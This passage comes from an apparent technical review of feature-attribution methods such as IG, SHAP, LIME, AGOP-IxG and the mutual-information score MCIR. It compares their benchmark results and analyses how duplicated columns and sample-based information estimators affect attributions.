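SmoothGrad did poorly mostly because it reports slopes, while the test measures how the output changes when a feature is revealed. For the model f(x) = x at x = −1, the slope is 1, but revealing the feature lowers the output from 0 to −1. A method that reports slopes will fail this test whenever features are below average, and LIME's scores seem to have behaved like slopes here. IG and SHAP report contributions relative to a reference, which suits the test better. The slope is more useful for the recourse question that Bilodeau and colleagues studied, and the methods' ranking there was closer to the reverse of the ranking here.

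No method consistently did best in tests that replaced the top fifth of the features or kept only those. On California Housing, replacing the features ablation ranked highest changed the prediction by 1.40 ± 0.07, compared with 1.07 ± 0.05 for Reveal-IG. Reveal-IG was more clearly ahead on stability. When the input changed slightly, the largest change in its scores averaged 2.19 ± 0.10 on Wine Quality, compared with 3.93 ± 0.06 for KernelSHAP and 5.49 ± 0.23 for IG. On Bike Sharing, LIME was the most stable, at 2.01 ± 0.02 against Reveal-IG's 2.47 ± 0.14, even though it got the directions wrong.

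On tables, Reveal-IG needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works for tree ensembles. But it takes about 1.5 seconds to explain one Bike Sharing prediction, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG, KernelSHAP or LIME. On photographs, it takes about seven times as long as IG.

### Tables with known informative features

None of these tests on real tables had a known correct ranking. The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* has three artificial tables with 20 columns each, and only the first five or six columns affect the label. The class scores are weighted sums in the first table, include sines, squares and a product in the second, and consist mainly of products of two features in the third.

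The paper's own method multiplies the input by a filtered gradient. To build the filter, it averages the products of every pair of partial derivatives over the training rows. The resulting matrix describes the directions in which the network's output usually varies. Multiplying a row's gradient by the main part of this matrix suppresses directions that rarely matter. The method is neither complete nor linear.

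| Method | Rank correlation with the truth: sums, nonlinear, products | Share of score on irrelevant columns: sums, nonlinear, products |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.24, 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64, 0.51, 0.47 | 0.16, 0.41, 0.50 |
| IG | 0.56, 0.40, 0.43 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.53 |
| Input times gradient | 0.52, 0.40, 0.43 | 0.30, 0.46, 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.70, 0.36, 0.23 | 0.17, 0.62, 0.63 |

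These are averages over four runs. Spreading the score evenly over all columns would put 0.75 of the score on irrelevant columns in the first two tables and 0.70 in the third, so LIME did only slightly better than an even spread on products. SHAP did better than IG on all three tables.

The networks may have used columns that are irrelevant to the labels. They reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, so they had memorised some of those errors, and the irrelevant columns may have helped. If so, a faithful method would give those columns some credit. The filter in AGOP-IxG removes small, inconsistent effects whether or not the network uses them, which improves AGOP-IxG's result on this measure.

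The reference ranking also favours a particular kind of score, because it multiplies each slope of the true formula by the feature's distance from its mean. Take the class score x₀x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1.5, 1), with means of zero and independent features. The reference values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which puts x₂ last. SHAP and IG divide the product between its two features and give 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which puts x₂ first. Both sets of values are correct by their own definitions, so part of the gap between SHAP or IG and a perfect result comes from defining a contribution differently. This can't explain the whole gap, because plain input times gradient has the same form as the reference and still did worse than SHAP.

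*AGOP-IxG* ran the retraining test on two real tabular datasets, one of incomes and one of credit card defaults, with a single ranking of the columns per method. The best and worst of the five methods differed by less than 0.01 in area under the accuracy curve. IG came first on incomes and LIME on defaults, where LIME's lead over SHAP was smaller than the variation between runs.

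## Tables with duplicated columns: conditional mutual information against SHAP

Real tables often record the same thing more than once. A loan table may list both monthly and annual income, and a forecasting table may list the last hour's electricity demand beside the average for the last day. Attribution methods differ greatly in how they score such columns, even when every score is computed exactly.

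### One column and its copy

Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is an exact copy of it. One model returns X₁. Another returns the average of X₁ and X₂, which equals X₁ on every row. The table gives the scores for X₁ and X₂, with the SHAP scores calculated for the row (1, 1).

| Score | Model returns X₁ | Model returns the average |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature information | 1, 1 bits | 1, 1 bits |
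| Information given the other column | 0, 0 bits | 0, 0 bits |
| SAGE with an information payoff | 0.5, 0.5 bits | 0.5, 0.5 bits |
| Leave one column out and retrain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

When two identical columns each determine a 1-bit output, each column's mutual information with the output is 1 bit, so the scores add up to 2 bits. Conditional mutual information gives both columns zero, because neither adds information once the other is known. SAGE, a Shapley method for whole datasets, measures how much a set of features lowers the model's average loss. It averages over the orders in which features can be added, and the first copy added gets the whole bit, so each column scores half a bit. Leaving a column out and retraining gives zero because the new model can use the copy.

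Only marginal SHAP distinguishes the two models, because it evaluates them on inputs such as (1, 0). But its scores can mislead someone who looks only at the ranking. If income's total credit is 10 and a model relies equally on four versions of income, each version gets 2.5 and ranks below an unrelated column with 3.

A crude remedy is to penalise every column that is closely correlated with another. *A New Technique for AI Explainability using Feature Association Map* (Ghosh, Das and Chakrabarti, 2026) divides each column's mutual information with the class label by a redundancy score. A column that correlates above 0.9 with another gets nine times the penalty of a column with no close correlations. On eight public tables, a random forest retrained on the top 30% of columns averaged 80.2% accuracy with this ranking and 71.8% with SHAP's. This is evidence that the ranking is a good way to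 choose columns for a new model, but the score never uses the output of the model it is supposed to explain.

### MCIR

The Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio (MCIR), which Sengupta and colleagues published in October 2026, does use the model's output, Q. For each column Xᵢ, it picks a small group of strongly related columns, the neighbourhood Φ, and computes two quantities:

U = I(Q; Xᵢ | X_Φ)

J = I(Q; X_Φ and Xᵢ together)

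U is what the column adds once its neighbours are known, and J is what the whole group carries. The score is

MCIR = 2U / (U + J)

J is never smaller than U, so the score lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the neighbours make the column redundant and 1 when the neighbours alone carry no information about the output.

For a small case, let a model return a fair bit A, and let B be a column that agrees with A on 90% of rows. Knowing B leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about A, so U = 0.47. The two columns together determine the output, so J = 1. The score of A is therefore 2 × 0.47 / 1.47 = 0.64. The score of B is zero, because it adds nothing once A is known. Changing how often the columns agree gives:

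| Agreement between A and B | U for A | MCIR of A | MCIR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MCIR ranks the two columns correctly until the copy is exact, but A's score falls from 1 to 0.15 and then to 0 while the model stays the same.

The division also means that MCIR measures a share of the information instead of an amount. A column that carries only 0.01 bits scores 1 if its neighbours carry no information. A column that adds 0.5 bits to neighbours that already carry 0.5 bits scores 0.67, so it ranks lower despite adding fifty times as much information.

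The choice of neighbours can matter even more. In the three-feature model f = X₁ − X₂, X₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with both X₂ and the unused X₃. X₁ scores 1 if its only neighbour is X₂ and 0 if its only neighbour is X₃.

Sengupta and colleagues usually consider neighbours with a correlation of at least 0.60, up to six per column. Their software then picks one neighbourhood size for all columns, weighing the stability of the ranking against the dependence left outside the neighbourhoods and their size. In a simulated table, it chose one neighbour per column in every run, whatever weights they gave the last two criteria.

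### Adding copies on purpose

Sengupta and colleagues got the clearest results in favour of MCIR when they added noisy copies of one column to tabular datasets. They used simulated household electricity data and UCI HAR, a public dataset with 561 measurements from smartphone sensors and six activities such as walking and sitting. The models were random forests, which average many decision trees. The table gives the share of total attribution that stayed on the original column. TreeSHAP is a fast form of SHAP for decision trees, and permutation importance shuffles a column and records the rise in error.

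| Data | Copies added | MCIR | TreeSHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated electricity | 1 | 0.635 | 0.414 | 0.475 |
| Simulated electricity | 8 | 0.509 | 0.052 | 0.187 |
| UCI HAR | 1 | 0.639 | 0.439 | 0.466 |
| UCI HAR | 8 | 0.503 | 0.055 | 0.189 |

TreeSHAP probably did nothing wrong here. It gives zero credit to a column that no tree splits on, and it gave credit to the copies, so the forests used them. With eight copies of the electricity column, the original kept 15% of the credit given to all nine columns, close to the 11% of an even split. This attribution is faithful to the forest if the forest used all nine about equally.

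MCIR left 85% of the family's credit on the original column, but no statistical score can show which of several interchangeable columns came first. Sengupta and colleagues say the result depends on ordering the neighbourhoods and knowing the original in advance. If every version had the others as neighbours, all of them would score close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that MCIR can keep most of the credit on one representative column, which makes a ranking easier to read.

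Adding copies of one column should not change how the other columns rank either. In one run, MCIR ranked the original columns in the same order with up to 32 copies, while TreeSHAP's ranking changed after the first. Another run compared the six pairs formed by four original columns. With five copies, MCIR reversed an average of 1.4 pairs and single-feature information reversed none. With ten copies, MCIR still reversed an average of 1.4, but single-feature information reversed 4.

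Another simulation tests faithfulness better because four known columns determined the output. The other columns were noise or imperfect stand-ins for those four.

| Method | Share of the four found in the top four | Credit given to stand-ins | Damage when top columns are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 0.825 | 0.013 | 0.660 |
| Leave one column out | 0.775 | 0.009 | 0.481 |
| Leave one out, weighted by region | 0.850 | 0.012 | 0.535 |
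| Shapley effects | 0.375 | 0.661 | 0.680 |

Shapley effects divide the variance of the output among the columns and, like conditional SHAP, account for correlations. They assigned two-thirds of the credit to stand-ins. MCIR did about as well as leaving columns out, which it resembles in theory, and took 0.07 seconds instead of 1.8 because it needs no retraining. The difference between 0.825 and 0.775 is small compared with the standard deviation of MCIR's result, which was 0.206 over ten runs.

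Shapley effects did worst at finding the right columns but ranked first on the test in the table's last column, which measures how fast the fit worsens as data columns are replaced by their means. A method can evidently score well on that test while crediting the wrong columns.

### Activity data, image representations and electricity demand

On UCI HAR without added copies, MCIR's top 20 columns overlapped with those of SHAP and SAGE by only about 5% (shared columns divided by all columns on either list), or about two columns. The rankings don't show which method was right. Sengupta and colleagues compare SAGE with the other methods only by how similar their rankings are. They also report no results for conditional mutual information without the division, so it is unclear what the division contributes.

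On UCI HAR, which has many correlated measurements, MCIR's top 20 columns overlapped by 95% with those of PCIR, an older score that rates each column without considering the others. Conditioning on neighbours therefore made very little difference, at least among the leading columns, although it was expected to matter on this kind of data.

MCIR was also less stable than SHAP when Sengupta and colleagues repeated the analysis on part of the data. They counted columns with a correlation above 0.85 as the same and compared the top 30 columns. The overlap was 0.97 for SHAP, 0.58 for MCIR and 0.50 for HSIC, a measure of dependence that can detect curved relations but ignores the other columns.

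Another set of stability figures is harder to use because Sengupta and colleagues report the same numbers for both UCI HAR, which has 561 columns, and a simulated table with 41. MCIR's top 30 features from a fifth of the data overlapped with its full-data list by 0.585, compared with 0.644 for SHAP and 0.674 for HSIC. An overlap of 0.585 would be far above chance with 561 columns, but two random lists of 30 from 41 columns would already overlap by about 0.58.

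MCIR did best on image representations. Sengupta and colleagues took the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 computes for each CIFAR-10 image just before its output layer, and trained a small network to classify the images from them. Deleting the 128 numbers that MCIR ranked highest lowered the accuracy from 96% to 84%, compared with 87% for PCIR, 89% for HSIC and 90% for single-feature information. Single-feature information may have done worse because the numbers that are most informative individually can repeat one another, so deleting them leaves other evidence in place. The comparison didn't include SHAP or a random choice of 128 numbers.

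The order reversed for electricity demand in five areas of Norway. In each area, a tree-based model forecast hourly household demand from 28 columns, including past demand, weather and the time of day. The table uses the same measure of damage as the simulation, so higher is better.

| Area | MCIR | TreeSHAP | Single-feature information | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO1 | 1.695 | 1.798 | 1.787 | 1.788 |
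| NO2 | 1.276 | 1.388 | 1.401 | 1.407 |
| NO3 | 1.881 | 2.017 | 2.030 | 2.025 |
| NO4 | 2.747 | 3.188 | 3.211 | 3.127 |
| NO5 | 1.418 | 1.591 | 1.582 | 1.581 |

MCIR came last in every area. In NO3, it ranked relative humidity first, ahead of the previous hour's demand. One likely reason is that past-demand columns have informative neighbours, which lowers their MCIR scores even when the model relies on them heavily. Another is that Sengupta and colleagues estimated each score from 200 rows with five neighbours. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.47 to 0.56 with those from the full data.

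### Estimating information from a sample

Counting doesn't work for columns of continuous numbers. The most common alternative is the nearest-neighbour estimator KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each row, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest row when x and y are considered together. It then counts how many rows lie within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y). With n rows in total, the information in bits is roughly the average of

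log₂(k × n / (n_x × n_y))

With k = 20 and n = 1,000, each count would include about 141 rows within the distance if x and y were unrelated, and the result would be about zero. If each count includes only 100 rows, the result is about 1 bit, because rows close in x also tend to be close in y.

MINE trains a neural network to distinguish real pairs of x and y from shuffled pairs, and uses its outputs to compute a lower bound on the mutual information. It must train a new network for every estimate. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained one network in advance on 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information. This network directly predicts the mutual information of a new dataset. The table gives the mean squared errors in their benchmark, where the true values ranged from 0 to 40.

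| Rows and kind of data | KSG | MINE | MIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100, familiar distributions | 30 | 6,300 | 3.1 |
| 300 to 500, familiar distributions | 27 | 120,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 to 100, new distributions | 37 | 7,100 | 8.0 |
| 300 to 500, new distributions | 43 | 33,000 | 8.8 |

MIST was far more accurate than KSG, which underestimates large values, and some of MINE's estimates were wildly wrong. These errors overstate the problem for classifiers, because a ten-class output carries at most 3.3 bits. An estimator can therefore do badly on this benchmark and still be usable for attribution. In a test closer to attribution, where 2 of 32 columns were informative, MIST also found those two more reliably than KSG and MINE did.

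MIST's error on new distributions didn't fall as the number of rows grew, and Gritsai and colleagues offer no guarantee that its estimates converge to the true value. MIST also estimates only plain mutual information. Conditional mutual information can be estimated by subtraction, as I(X;Y|Z) = I(X,Z;Y) − I(Z;Y), but the errors in the two estimates may not cancel. Even the best result in the table corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5, which would hide the small differences that matter for near-copies.

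### Why more neighbours make the estimate worse

Estimating conditional mutual information requires comparing rows that agree on the conditioning columns, and each added column leaves fewer such rows. If the columns are independent fair bits, 1,000 rows split into groups of about 500 with one conditioning column, about 31 with five, and about one with ten, which is too few to compare.

When columns are continuous, a row's nearest neighbours get farther away as conditioning columns are added. Suppose 1,000 rows are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. In two dimensions, a square that holds five rows has sides of about 0.07. Five conditioning columns, the feature and the output make seven dimensions, where a cube that holds five rows has sides of about 0.47, so neighbours can differ by almost half the range of every column.

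Sengupta and colleagues measured the effect on simulated data with 24 columns. Besides KSG, they used a Gaussian copula estimator, which replaces values by their ranks, maps the ranks to a normal distribution and computes the information from correlations. They compared this estimator's ranking on 2,000 rows with its ranking on 5,000 rows. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.64 with one neighbour to 0.31 with twelve.

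KSG behaved differently. Its agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.69, but between 18% and 38% of its estimates across the experiment were negative, and true mutual information is never negative. MCIR sets those estimates to zero, and a ranking with many zero scores can look stable without being accurate.

The two estimators also ranked the same columns differently. On one sample of the electricity data, with the same neighbourhoods, their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.58 and shared about six of their top ten columns. The Gaussian copula estimator is fast, but it misses some relations completely. For example, if x is symmetric around zero and the output is x², their correlation is still zero after each is mapped to a normal distribution, so the estimate is zero.

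Sengupta and colleagues tried to choose automatically between the KSG and Gaussian copula estimators by taking the one whose scores varied less between random resamples. This rule can favour the worse estimator, because the scores of an estimator that misses the same relation every time vary very little. With 3,000 rows and two neighbours, the rule chose the Gaussian copula in two-thirds of the runs, although the copula's top ten contained 57% of the relevant groups of columns, compared with 77% for KSG.

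### A zero for a column the model uses

Sengupta and colleagues also constructed a case in which MCIR fails. The output is

Q = 2.5X₃ + 0.5X₄ − 0.5X₅ + noise

where X₃ is the product of X₁ and X₂ plus noise, X₄ is the sine of X₁, and X₅ is the cosine of X₂. The table also has 25 columns of pure noise. On average, MCIR's top five contained only 61% of the three columns in the formula, while the top five of single-feature information, HSIC and permutation importance always contained all three.

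They blame the search for neighbours, because correlations don't reveal that X₁ and X₂ are related to X₃ through a product. But the search works as intended for X₄, whose correlation of 0.92 with X₁ makes X₁ its obvious neighbour. Once X₁ is known, X₄ adds nothing, so its true MCIR score is exactly zero even though the formula uses X₄ directly.

The noise columns can then rank above it. If the estimates for a noise column are U = 0.0005 bits and J = 0.0007 bits, its score is 0.83. Sengupta and colleagues flag very small denominators for this reason.

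A score of zero therefore means that a column adds no information about the output beyond what the neighbouring columns provide. The model may still rely on that column completely. For example, if a model returns X₁ and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, then X₁ scores zero even though the model uses nothing else.

The zero score is useful to someone who wants to collect less data and is willing to retrain the model. It justifies dropping one of the two columns, but not both, because once X₂ is gone, X₁ no longer has a duplicate and its score rises from 0 to 1.

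Scoring the copies as a group avoids giving each one a score of zero, since together they carry the full bit of information, but the group score doesn't show which copy the model uses.
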